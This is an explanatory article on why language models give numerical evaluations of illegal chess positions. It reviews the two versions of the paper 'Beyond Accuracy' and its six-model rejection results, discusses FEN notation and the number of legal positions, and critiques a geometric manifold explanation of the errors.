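# Why language models give confident evaluations of illegal chess positions

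## What is an illegal chess position, and what does it mean to evaluate one?

An illegal chess position is an arrangement of pieces and game data that no sequence of legal moves from the starting position can produce. For example, any position with a White pawn on g1, the square where column (file) g meets row (rank) 1, is illegal because rank 1 is the rank nearest White, and White's pawns start on rank 2 and only move forward. Large language models, programs that learn from text to predict how a text continues, often score such positions as if they were ordinary ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), as revised in November 2026, reports that four of six models answered with a number when given a position with a White pawn on g1. The first version, of December 2025, offers a geometric explanation of such answers, which the revision drops.

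### A position as a line of text

The models in this experiment saw no board. They received a line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a code for single chess positions that goes back to the Scottish journalist David Forsyth, who published it in 1883. Steven Edwards extended it for computers in 1993. The FEN of the starting position is

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

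and consists of six fields with spaces between them.

| Field | At the start | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | `rnbqkbnr/…/RNBQKBNR` | The ranks from 8 down to 1, with slashes between them. Capitals stand for White's pieces (K king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight, P pawn), small letters for Black's, and a digit for that many empty squares in a row |
| Side to move | `w` | White moves next; `b` would mean Black |
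| Castling rights | `KQkq` | White (capitals) and Black (small letters) each keep the right to castle, a joint move of king and rook, on the king's side and the queen's side |
| En passant square | `-` | The square that a pawn has just skipped with a double step, on which an enemy pawn might capture it; here there is none |
| Halfmove clock | `0` | Moves by either player since the last capture or pawn move |
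| Move number | `1` | Goes up by one after each move by Black |

The piece placement does not name squares such as g1. A pawn on g1 is the capital P in a final group such as `6P1` (six empty squares, a pawn, one empty square), so a reader has to count to find the file.

A FEN records a single position, while the other common format, Portable Game Notation (PGN), lists the moves of a game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a mapping from legal move lists to FENs, in which each list produces exactly one FEN. Legal positions are the outputs of this mapping. FEN notation can also describe far more positions than these, because it doesn't record how the pieces reached their squares, and anyone can type a FEN that no legal game produces.

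### Centipawns, mate scores and win probability

Evaluating a chess position means judging which side stands better and by how much. Chess engines, programs that search through possible continuations, score positions in centipawns (cp), or hundredths of a pawn. When scores are given from White's point of view, +100 cp means White has an advantage worth about one pawn, and a negative score favours Black. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, offers five possible evaluations of a position (−400, −200, 0, +200 and +400 cp) and bases the correct answer on engine evaluations.

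The centipawn scale has no natural value for a position where one side can force checkmate, because no material advantage is equivalent to a decided game. *ChessQA* skips engine lines that end in mate. In the revised version of their paper, Hu and colleagues instead told their models to write a very large number, such as +30,000 cp if White mates and −30,000 cp if Black does. They also asked for White's win probability as a decimal between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored one position at −450 cp and gave White a win probability of 0.15.

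An engine's score is an estimate. For another position in the revised version, Stockfish, the reference engine, returned −637 cp at search depth 12 and a forced mate in eight moves for Black at depth 18. The deeper search changed the score a great deal, but both results are estimates of the same fact, that Black wins.

### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model can produce a score without search. A tokenizer first splits the FEN into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary and may not line up with squares or pieces. The model then looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token, and its successive layers combine these lists so that they carry information about the surrounding text. The first version of *Beyond Accuracy* writes ψ(*s*) for the token sequence of a position *s*, and *z* = *E*(ψ(*s*)) for the embedding of that sequence,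 a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Any two inputs have a distance between them in this space, whether or not either is a legal chess position.

The model uses its final layer to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary being the next one. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The model generates the digits in a score of +250 in the same way.

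Under the instructions in the revised version, the model must silently check the FEN for rule violations and then fill in three fields in order: the centipawn score, the win probability and an error message. For an illegal position, both numbers must be "null", meaning empty. An answer with no score is called a null answer, and it counts as a rejection if the position is illegal. An answer with a score is called a numerical evaluation, and it counts as a failure if the position is illegal. Because the score field comes first, the model has to choose between "null" and a number before it writes anything about an error, unless it has already reasoned in hidden text.

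### Malformed, invalid and unreachable

Some strings look like FEN but don't describe a board. The first version of the paper prints the g1 position as `1k6/8/8/8/8/8/8/7K/6P1 w - - 89 156`, which has nine ranks. A chessboard has eight, so the string is malformed, and there is no position to judge as legal or illegal.

Take out one of the empty ranks and a board appears, with Black's king on b8, White's king on h2 and the pawn on g1. This is a position, and a simple validity check is enough to condemn it. The programming library python-chess contains such a check. The conditions in python-chess' *Source code for chess* include

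- a missing king or one too many;
- too many pawns or pieces on one side;
- pawns on the first or last rank;
- castling rights or en passant squares that do not fit the board;
- a check against the side that is not to move, which would mean that its last move left its own king open to capture;
- checks that no last move could have given.

Hu and colleagues confirm in the revised version that python-chess reports their g1 position as invalid. The first version lists the kinds of violation they had in mind, and nearly all are of this sort: extra or missing kings, both kings in check at once, pawns on the first or eighth rank, impossible castling rights, and inconsistent en passant squares. The list also includes material that could never arise, such as too many bishops on dark squares, which is harder to detect because one may have to compare the number of bishops with the number of pawns that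 could have promoted.

A position can pass every condition in python-chess' list and still be illegal. Change one letter in the FEN of the starting position, so that Black is to move:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1`

No game can lead to this position with Black to move, even though it has the right kings, the right number of pawns and no checks. All 32 pieces are present and all the pawns are on their starting squares, so the bishops, queens and kings can't have moved. Castling rights are intact, so the rooks haven't moved either. Only the knights can have moved, and a knight changes the colour of its square with every move. Each side has one knight on a light square and one on a dark square, as at the start, so each side has made an even number of moves. Because White moves first, White has made either the same number of moves as Black or one more. Both totals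 are even, so they must be equal, which makes it White's turn.

Failing a validity check therefore proves a position illegal, while passing one does not prove it legal.

### How rare legal positions are

The best figure for the number of legal positions comes from sampling. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (2025), John Tromp explains that he drew 2 million positions at random and, with many helpers, determined whether each was legal. Showing that a position was legal required a proof game, a sequence of legal moves that leads to it from the start, and showing that it was illegal required a proof that no such game exists. Neither is easy to find in general. According to a post in Tromp's thread, proving a position illegal can take many pages of case analysis. Peter Österlund, who wrote the software that did much of the work, estimated in the TalkChess thread *On the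 number of chess positions* that a sample of 100 million would keep his 24-core computer busy for about 100 days and still leave some positions undecided.

Tromp numbered a large set of encodable positions so that he could sample them by drawing whole numbers at random. Of the first million draws, 56,011 were legal. After a small correction for the few positions that have more than one number, this sample gave an estimate of 4.79 × 10^44 legal positions. A second sample gave 4.853 × 10^44. The combined estimate, which Tromp published in *On the number of chess positions* on Chess.com, is (4.822 ± 0.028) × 10^44.

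In another of Tromp's posts, a position numbered about 4.363 × 10^45 is almost exactly halfway through the ranking, so the whole numbered set has about 8.73 × 10^45 positions. About 5.5% of them are legal.

One in eighteen is not rare, but the fraction changes enormously with the set used for comparison. A post on the chess site Lichess treats the board as a 64-letter password in which each letter is one of twelve pieces or an empty square. That allows 13^64 placements, most of them absurd. The set of all ASCII strings as long as the starting position's FEN is even larger. That FEN has 56 characters, and ASCII has 128 possible characters for each place, which gives 128^56 strings.

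| Space of comparison | Approximate size | Legal share |
|---|---|---|
| All strings of 56 ASCII characters | 10^118 | about 1 in 10^73, give or take a few powers of ten for the move counters |
| All placements of pieces on 64 squares | 2 × 10^71 | less than 1 in 10^26 |
| Positions in Tromp's numbering | 8.7 × 10^45 | about 1 in 18 |

The first version of *Beyond Accuracy* treats valid FENs as a subset of all bit strings of a given length, and bases its picture of a thin "manifold" of legal positions on this comparison. Almost any structured text, including grammatical English, is extremely rare among those strings. A tester who takes a legal position and breaks one rule is choosing from a much smaller set. The rarity of legal FENs also doesn't measure how far they are from illegal ones, since the two can differ by a single letter.

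Tromp concedes that the vast majority of legal positions "look weird". Much of the weirdness comes from promotion, the rule by which a pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece. Daniel Gourion, a mathematician at Avignon, proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal diagrams are possible without promotion, which is millions of times fewer than Tromp's total. Kirill Kryukov notes in *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames* that Claude Shannon's 1950 figure of roughly 10^43 included some illegal positions, with pawns on the first rank or both kings in check, and excluded legal ones that arise from captures and promotions.

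### Why an illegal position has no correct value

A legal position has a true value even when nobody knows it. Let a win for White count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A finished game has its result as its value, and every earlier position *s* gets its value from the positions *s′* that one legal move can reach:

*V*(*s*) = max *V*(*s′*) if White is to move, and *V*(*s*) = min *V*(*s′*) if Black is to move.

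Engines estimate a position's game-theoretic value in centipawns, a finer scale than win, draw or loss. That value is defined recursively, so it depends on rules that determine the available moves and when the game ends. If Black has no king, White can never give checkmate. If White has two kings, the rules don't specify which one Black has to mate. They also don't specify whether a pawn on g1 could move two squares. Hu and colleagues therefore write in the revised version of their paper that the g1 position has no game-theoretic value, although Stockfish returned +511 cp for it. Stockfish ran its usual calculation on input it wasn't designed for, so its number can't be used to judge the models' evaluations.

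This argument is weaker for positions that are merely unreachable. If Black were to move first from the starting position, play could continue as ordinary chess with the colors' roles reversed, and a small advantage for Black would be a sensible evaluation. It would count as a failure only under the task's instructions, which forbid scores for illegal positions. This matters little for the evidence from *Beyond Accuracy*, because a validity check would catch most of the violations that its first version lists.

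Evaluating an illegal position is also a different error from proposing an illegal move. Whether a move is legal depends on the position in which a player makes it, and software can list the legal moves for any given board; python-chess counts 20 in the starting position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that, on boards with randomly placed pieces, between 21.9% (GPT-5 with moderate reasoning) and 99.3% (GPT-3.5) of the moves models proposed were illegal when the side to move was in check, and between 0.9% and 87.8% when it was not. The only constraint on the random placement was that the side not to move must not be in check, so some of these boards may be unreachable, but each still has a definite list of legal moves against which to mark an answer. A low rate of illegal moves therefore shows that a model can follow the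 rules from a given board, but not that it can recognize an impossible board, such as one with a White pawn on g1.

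## How often do language models evaluate illegal positions?

In late November 2025, Hu and colleagues tested whether six language models recognize illegal chess positions by giving each model 500 of them. The prompt told the models not to score illegal positions, but they did so in 764 of the 3,000 queries (25.5%), according to the revised version of the paper. DeepSeek Chat scored more than half of its positions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored one in 25.

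### Six models from late 2025

The illegal positions were one of seven 500-item test sets in a study of whether language models give matching evaluations to positions that are equivalent in chess. The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo. According to the revised version, the stored outputs date from between 28 November and 1 December 2025.

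Each model got one query per position at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable next token. This makes results easier to repeat, but it hides how probable the other answers were and may favour empty answers. Suppose a model gives "null" a 40% probability as the start of the score field, and "1", "2" and a minus sign 20% each. At temperature 0 it always writes "null", but with random sampling it would write a number 60% of the time. The rejection rates could therefore be lower in ordinary use, and one answer per position isn't enough to measure by how much.

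Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before it answered, by generating hidden text first. The other five models had to begin with the score. xAI also offered Grok with a reasoning mode, but in the first version of the paper Hu and colleagues explain that they switched it off because chess notation triggered very long chains of reasoning, which used far more time and tokens than the other models needed. This was a reasonable practical choice, but it means the study can only compare one reasoning model with five non-reasoning models from five other companies.

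### Positions with more than one fault

The first version describes a design in which the researchers would break one rule at a time and keep the rest of the FEN valid. They generated the positions by playing random legal moves from the starting position, so that the models could not have memorized them from famous games.

The revised version describes six construction patterns and states that the resulting set is much messier. Of the 500 positions, 369 break more than one rule, so at most 131 break exactly one. Some positions do not contain the violation named in their label.

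A model needs to notice only one fault to reject a position, so a set in which many positions have several faults is probably easier than the one the first version describes, and the rejection rates may overstate how well the models detect illegal positions. The labels also omit some violations, which makes them a poor guide to which rules a model checks. For example, a model might reject a position labelled for its castling rights because of a pawn on the eighth rank.

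A validity check could supply better labels. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) used the one in python-chess to grade pictures of chessboards made by image generators, after recovering a FEN from each picture. Those models drew illegal boards rather than evaluating them, but the same check would work on any list of FENs.

Random play produces strange positions even before a fault is added. The pawn on g1, for example, comes from a position with two kings and one pawn, at move 156, after 89 moves by either side without a capture or a pawn move. Strange positions can cause errors on their own. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* found that GPT-4o chose illegal moves in 32.7% of positions fairly close to ordinary play and in 51.7% of positions with randomly placed pieces, excluding positions in which it was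 in check. Random placement makes positions stranger than random play does, and choosing a move is a different task from evaluating a position. Still, it's hard to know how much of the result for illegal positions comes from the illegality and how much from the unusual boards. Unusual boards could raise the rate at which models evaluate illegal positions, because they are harder to read, or lower it, because they may look more suspicious.

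### A prompt that lists the violations

The models received two messages. The first was a system message, which sets the model's role: "You estimate chess engine-like evaluations and must answer strictly in JSON." JSON is a text format with named fields. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system message also described the required fields.

The second message contains the FEN and a procedure in three steps:

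1. Validate the FEN. The prompt names several kings of one colour, pawns on the first or eighth rank, impossible castling rights and invalid en passant squares, and adds "any other rule violations".
2. If the position is legal, work out material, king safety and forcing threats.
3. Convert the evaluation to White's point of view.

The first step also contains the order to return null for an illegal position, and the closing rules repeat it.

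The prompt made this test easier by including a warning that positions might be illegal and describing the exact fault in the g1 position. Someone who mistypes a FEN and asks who stands better gives no such warning, so a model would probably evaluate more illegal positions in casual use than it did in this test. Hu and colleagues didn't run the test without the warning, so their figures don't show how much it helped.

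Other parts of the prompt also discourage models from rejecting a position. The system message tells the model to estimate evaluations. The prompt also forbids any text before the JSON object, so the five models that did not reason could not write out the board and count squares before answering. The models also had to find a position's faults from its FEN. The researchers wrote a second prompt for positions described in words, where a misplaced pawn would appear as "Pawn g1", but they used it only in the test that compares the two formats.

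The last rule in the prompt tells a model that is *uncertain* about a legal position to leave the numbers empty too and explain briefly in the error field. A null answer can therefore mean that the model judged the position illegal or that it was uncertain, and either counts as a rejection if the position is illegal. The rejection counts show how often a model withheld a score, which is at least as often as it found a violation.

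The first version sets a stricter standard. To pass, a model must state that the position is illegal, name the broken rule, give no evaluation, and recommend no move. The JSON object has no field for a move, so the last condition cannot distinguish between models. The revised version counts null answers.

### The results

The revised version gives these counts for the 500 positions. A failed call is a request that returned no usable answer.

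| Model | Rejected | Failed calls | Scored | Share scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 | 0 | 20 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 450 | 0 | 50 | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 396 | 0 | 104 | 20.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 370 | 41 | 89 | 17.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 278 | 0 | 222 | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 221 | 0 | 279 | 55.8% |
| All six | 2,195 | 41 | 764 | 25.5% |

The pooled figure depends heavily on which models are included. DeepSeek Chat and Grok 4.1 Fast account for 501 of the 764 scores, and without them the figure falls to 13.2%. No model rejected every position, but each rejected at least two in five, so none simply ignored the instruction.

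Random selection of positions can't explain the large differences between models. If the 500 positions are independent draws, a rejection rate *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), which is 2.2 percentage points for DeepSeek Chat and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The range within two standard errors of the measured rate is about 40% to 49% for DeepSeek Chat and 94% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

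The ranking of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo is much less certain because it depends on how one treats Kimi's 41 failed calls. Claude rejected 79.2% of its positions. Kimi rejected 74.0% of all 500, but 80.6% of the 459 for which it returned an answer.

The researchers also reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), and they concede in the revised version that they can't rule out filters there, meaning software between the user and the model that may block an input or change an output. If a filter intervened, an empty answer would reflect the company's service rather than the model's grasp of chess. A filter that checks whether chess positions are legal seems unlikely, but one that reacts to odd or malformed input is more plausible.

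### Does a better evaluator reject more?

The models' ranking by accuracy on legal positions differs from their ranking by how often they rejected illegal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, with scores that differed from Stockfish's by an average of 330 cp, but it came third in rejections. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the most illegal positions, although its accuracy was the second worst.

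Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the six models, it is 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the advantage of being the only model that reasoned first. For the other five models, the correlation is 0.8. Five models are far too few to establish a connection, but also too few to rule one out.

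A rejection rate can also mislead on its own, because a model that always answers "null" would score 100%. The natural control is how often each model withholds a score for legal positions. The revised version contains the necessary counts for another test set of 500 legal positions and the same positions with the colours swapped, 1,000 queries in all. The table below compares that set with the illegal positions. "No score" covers both null answers and failed calls because the counts for the legal set don't separate them. The accuracy errors come from the first version, and the revision repeats the figure for Claude.

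| Model | Average error (cp) | No score, illegal positions | No score, legal positions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 79.2% | 1.7% | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 90.0% | 2.2% | 87.8 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 82.2% | 9.6% | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 44.2% | 2.4% | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 96.0% | 15.1% | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 55.6% | 15.8% | 39.8 |

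GPT-5.1 distinguished legal from illegal positions best, measured by the difference between the rates at which it withheld a score from each. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first place on this measure because it withheld a score from about one legal position in seven, as well as from nearly every illegal one. GPT-5.1 withheld a score from only one legal position in 45. Grok 4.1 Fast falls below DeepSeek Chat for the same reason. DeepSeek Chat rarely withheld a score from legal positions, so its 221 rejections are unlikely to come from a general tendency to leave the score field empty.

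Excluding Gemini again, the order by this difference is GPT-5.1, Claude, Kimi, DeepSeek and Grok, which is the accuracy ranking with the first two swapped. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different positions and a null answer may reflect uncertainty. It also depends on the kind of legal position, since the models often declared legal positions illegal after the board was rotated. Still, it weakens the impression that rejecting illegal positions is unrelated to skill at evaluating legal ones.

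### The pawn on g1

The position with the White pawn on g1 is number 324 in the illegal set. There is no subtlety in the fault. A pawn on the first rank is one of the violations named in the prompt, and only three pieces are on the board. In the revised version, Hu and colleagues list what each model returned:

| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rejected, with an error message that names the pawn on g1 |
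| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 cp |
| GPT-5.1 | +250 cp |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +950 cp |
| DeepSeek Chat | +10,000 cp, win probability 1.0, no error message |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | Failed call |

Gemini's message shows that it found the right fault, which a null alone would not show. The four scores range from a level game to a certain win for White. One might expect the same disagreement over an ordinary ending with a king and pawn against a king, which White wins if the pawn promotes and usually draws otherwise, so the scores don't distinguish this position from an ordinary one.

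The answers also don't indicate what went wrong. A model might have miscounted the empty squares and put the pawn on another rank, or placed the pawn correctly and scored the position anyway. The answer format allows an explanation only in the error field, which DeepSeek Chat set to null.

Stockfish's +511 cp does not support GPT-5.1's +250 or Grok's +950, because the position has no correct value. The engine behaved much like the four models, but unlike them, it was not told to check the position first.

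The revised version of the paper counts DeepSeek's answer as a failure, but in the first version Hu and colleagues describe the 10,000 as a sentinel, a special number that signals an illegal or finished position, and praise the model for respecting the rules better than Stockfish. The prompt doesn't support this reading. It specifies null for illegal positions, gives −10,000 to +10,000 as the typical range of scores, and defines no number as a code for anything except mate, for which it suggests ±30,000. DeepSeek's other two fields also contradict the reading, since a model reporting an illegal position would hardly give White a 100% chance of winning and leave out the error message.

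### Corrections between the two versions

Some numbers differ in the first version. Its table lists 411 rejections for Kimi K2 Turbo because it includes the 41 failed calls. A failed call contains no score, so a program that looks only for a number will count it as a rejection. The revised version counts failed calls separately, which lowers Kimi's total to 370 and moves it from third place to fourth, behind Claude. Claude's count also fell, from 397 to 396.

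Besides its table of rejections, the first version of the paper reports how many "hallucinations" each model produced, defining a hallucination as a numerical score for an illegal position. By that definition, each model's hallucinations and rejections should add up to 500, apart from failed calls, but they don't.

| Model | Rejections, first version | Remainder out of 500 | "Hallucinations", first version |
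|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 | 20 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 450 | 50 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 397 | 103 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 221 | 279 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 278 | 222 | 117 |

The figure for GPT-5.1 is its stated total of 2,091 errors minus 1,544 consistency errors and 495 tactical errors, which leaves 52. This is slightly too high, while the other four figures are far too low. The worst model also differs between the two measures. Grok 4.1 Fast has the most hallucinations, but DeepSeek Chat has the fewest rejections.

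The way answers were flagged may explain part of this. According to the first version's discussion of the g1 pawn, the automated pipeline had flagged DeepSeek's answer as a hallucination "due to the divergence from Stockfish". If the pipeline flagged only scores that were far from Stockfish's, it would have missed every illegal position where the two scores happened to be similar. The counts would then be too low, though this wouldn't explain the extra two for GPT-5.1. It would also be a poor way to count, because matching Stockfish's score doesn't make it correct to evaluate an illegal position.

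The discrepancy affects conclusions about individual models. The first version reports a "near-zero" hallucination rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on 26 cases, but the paper's own table of rejections shows that Claude failed to reject about one illegal position in five. The first version's geometric theory also uses the lower counts, contrasting Grok's 117 cases with Gemini's 7. Those two models still differ in the corrected table, where Grok has 222 scores and Gemini has 20. But DeepSeek Chat scored more illegal positions than any other model, and the theory's account of illegal positions doesn't discuss it.

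### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of this test on models released in 2026, so the figures describe systems that were current in late 2025.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different task, chess commentary. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examines factual errors in commentary written by language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Open-weight models mostly made elementary mistakes, such as placing pieces on the wrong squares or continuing with illegal moves. The two frontier models largely avoided errors about the current position, but made mistakes when describing variations several moves long, where the position they described gradually stopped matching the moves.

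Most of the violations that Hu and colleagues list are visible on the board without calculating any moves. A model that reads the board more reliably should be more likely to spot them, so rejection rates may well have risen since 2025. But a model that comments well on a position can still fail to reject it, because it can assume the position is legal. In the 2025 test, four of the six models gave the g1 position a score even though they had been given a warning about such pawns.

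*RetroChessBench* (2026) addresses a harder part of the problem, reconstructing and proving a position's history. Such proofs matter for illegal positions that would pass a validity check, such as the starting position with Black to move. Few of the violations listed for the 2025 test require this kind of proof, so a model could have rejected all 500 positions in that test and still missed illegal positions that do.

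## How does the manifold picture explain these evaluations?

The first version of *Beyond Accuracy*, from December 2025, gives a geometric explanation for the scores of illegal positions. Hu and colleagues argue that legal positions form a thin "manifold" in the space of possible inputs, and that a language model learns a thicker version that also includes nearby illegal positions. The November 2026 revision drops this account. It is still worth examining because it makes testable predictions, and its weak points show what a better explanation would need to supply.

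### What a manifold is

A manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space up close. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold. It curves through three-dimensional space, but any small part is close enough to flat for a street map, and two numbers are enough to locate a point on it. A circle drawn on paper is a one-dimensional manifold, because a point moving along it can only go forwards or back, even though the paper has two dimensions.

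In machine learning, the manifold hypothesis applies this idea to data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the claim that natural data lie around surfaces with few dimensions inside a space with many. A greyscale photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is one point in a space of a million dimensions, and nearly every point in that space is visual noise. Photographs of one chair from all sides occupy a tiny part of the space. They form a continuous surface of a few dimensions because the camera can move smoothly around the chair.

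In the chess version, the large space contains the embeddings of all possible inputs, and the legal positions are the thin surface.

### From a thin set to a thick one

In the manifold picture, legal positions are isolated points, and almost no string of characters encodes one. A model is trained on only a small sample of them and must also handle positions it has never seen. It therefore learns a continuous function of the embeddings rather than a list of positions, and what it learns about one position carries over to nearby points. As a result, the learned manifold, the region the model treats as ordinary, is continuous and thicker than the set of legal positions.

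Take a simple ending with White's king on e1, a White pawn on e2 and Black's king on e8:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K3 w - - 0 1`

Deleting the Black king changes the first group from `4k3` to `8` and leaves the rest of the line alone:

`8/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K3 w - - 0 1`

No game can lead to this position, so it lies off the legal manifold. But the two lines are almost the same text, and the account assumes that their embeddings are almost the same too. Write *M* for the legal manifold, dist(*z*, *M*) for the distance from an embedding *z* to the nearest point of *M*, and τ for the thickness of the learned manifold. The position without a Black king then satisfies

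0 < dist(*z*, *M*) < τ.

The left half of this line means the position is illegal, and the right half means the model still treats it as ordinary.

The model then interpolates, estimating the value at a new point from the values at known points nearby. If the nearby legal positions score about +300 cp, the new point gets a similar score. Nothing in this process marks where the model should stop producing scores.

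An argument from the revised version, which Hu and colleagues apply there only to legal positions, strengthens this last step. A function that gives very different outputs for two inputs that are close together must be steep between them. Suppose a model should write "null" with probability 0.1 for a legal position and 0.9 for its illegal neighbour, and their embeddings are a distance *d* apart. The probability must then rise at an average rate of at least 0.8/*d* between them, so halving the distance doubles the required steepness. Networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, tend to fit the smooth parts of a function first. A sharp boundary between legal positions and their close illegal neighbours would therefore be among the last things a model learns.

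This makes a missing boundary plausible but not inevitable. Hu and colleagues point out that self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, has no fixed limit on how sharply its output can change when its input changes. Language models also handle many cases where one character changes the meaning, such as a minus sign in front of a number. GPT-5.1 rejected nine in ten illegal positions, so it must have some way of separating most of them from legal ones.

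### Flat entropy and the energy well

Two formulas in the first version turn the picture into claims about probabilities. One concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

*H*(*Y* | *x*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the answer *y* given the input *x*, and the sum runs over all answers. If four answers each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is about 1.36 bits. If one has 100%, the entropy is zero.

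In the manifold picture, the entropy of the model's output stays roughly constant near the manifold, so *H*(*Y* | *x′*) ≈ *H*(*Y* | *x*) for a legal position *x* and an illegal neighbour *x′*. The model would be about as confident in evaluating an endgame if the Black king were missing, and a program that checked the output for uncertainty would find none.

Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why the model writes a number. A model could give "null" a probability of 99% whenever a king is missing and some particular score a probability of 99% whenever the position is legal. It would reject those illegal positions almost every time, yet its entropy would be equally low in both cases, because entropy depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are.

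The other formula accounts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored very few illegal positions. It borrows from energy-based models, which assign every input a number called its energy, *U*(*x*), and convert it into a probability:

*p*(*x*) = e^(−*U*(*x*)) / *Z*

*Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Low energy means high probability, and each extra unit of energy divides the probability by about 2.7. An "energy well" is a region of low energy surrounded by higher energy. In the first version, Gemini's legal positions sit in a well with steep walls, so a small step off the legal manifold raises the energy sharply, which gives Gemini a sharp rejection boundary. This version contrasts Gemini with Grok 4.1 Fast.

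Hu and colleagues had no access to the inner workings of either model. The only evidence for the well is that Gemini gave few scores, which is what the well is supposed to explain. The account can fit any number of scores, because it assigns a thick manifold to models that fail and a steep well to models that succeed. Gemini was also the only one of the six models that reasoned before it answered, which could be a more ordinary explanation for its few scores.

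The counts in the revised version also don't fit a well whose walls surround the legal positions. In the rotation test, which turned legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, Gemini gave no score for 310 of 1,000 legal positions. At most 144 of these can be failed calls, because Gemini had 144 failed calls across all seven test sets. It therefore returned a null answer for at least 166 legal positions, and the walls of a well that fitted these answers would have to cut through the legal set.

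The first version's appendix also fits the manifold account poorly. Hu and colleagues mistakenly read DeepSeek Chat's 10,000 as a rejection. To support that reading, they suggest in the appendix that the model recognized the pawn on g1 as a severe out-of-distribution anomaly, meaning something very unlike its training data. Under the manifold account, the model should process a position with one misplaced pawn as an ordinary one.

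### What the account predicts

If the account is right, models should score illegal positions more often when they are close to the legal set. The 500 illegal positions differ a good deal in how close they are. According to the revised version, a program placed the pieces by six patterns, including a missing Black king, a second White king, and pawns on every square from rank 2 to rank 7. A board that lacks only a king is much closer to a legal position than a board with 48 pawns. The revised version reports rejections by model, not by pattern, but Hu and colleagues have published the models' answers, so anyone could make the comparison.

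If a model scored boards with forty-eight pawns less often than other illegal boards, the result would fit the manifold account, because such boards are far from any legal position. It would equally fit a model that checks for faults and misses the less obvious ones, because forty-eight pawns are very easy to notice.

The account also predicts that an illegal position gets a score similar to that of the nearest legal one. The ideal test would use pairs of positions that differ only in the fault that makes one of them illegal, such as the two endings above. The illegal set contains no such pairs because the program built its positions from scratch.

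The g1 position raises a further difficulty because "nearest" can mean several things. With Black's king on b8 and White's king on h2, one repair moves the pawn up to g2. White then wins, because White's king reaches the squares in front of the pawn before Black's king can. Another repair removes the pawn, which leaves only the two kings and is a draw. Grok's +950 cp and DeepSeek's +10,000 cp fit the first repair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0 cp fits the second. Unless the distances between embeddings determine which legal position is nearest, almost any score will match some nearby legal position.

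Finally, if the manifold picture is right, the model should be as certain about illegal positions as it is about legal ones. Testing this requires the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, which neither version of the paper reports. The win probability that a model writes in its answer can't replace them, because it describes the game and not the model's certainty.

### How far the geometry holds

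Chess positions don't form a continuous surface as photographs of a chair do, because a camera can stop anywhere between two viewpoints but a pawn can't stand halfway between g2 and g3. Mathematicians do count a set of isolated points as a manifold of dimension zero, but that definition covers any finite list of FENs, including illegal ones, so it doesn't distinguish legal positions from illegal ones. The continuous surface in the account has to come from the model's embeddings, so the account is a claim about the model rather than about chess.

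There is some evidence against smooth surfaces even there. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the embeddings of single tokens in four open models (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance *r* of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension *n*, this count grows roughly like *r*^*n*, so doubling the distance multiplies the count by about four in two dimensions and eight in three. A graph of the count against *r*, with both axes logarithmic, should then be a straight line with slope *n*.

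The line had a significant break for many tokens, and the estimated dimension varied widely between tokens. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the tokens of these models don't lie on a manifold, or at least not on a gently curved one. They expect small changes of wording near the irregular tokens to cause large changes in the output, which is the opposite of smooth interpolation.

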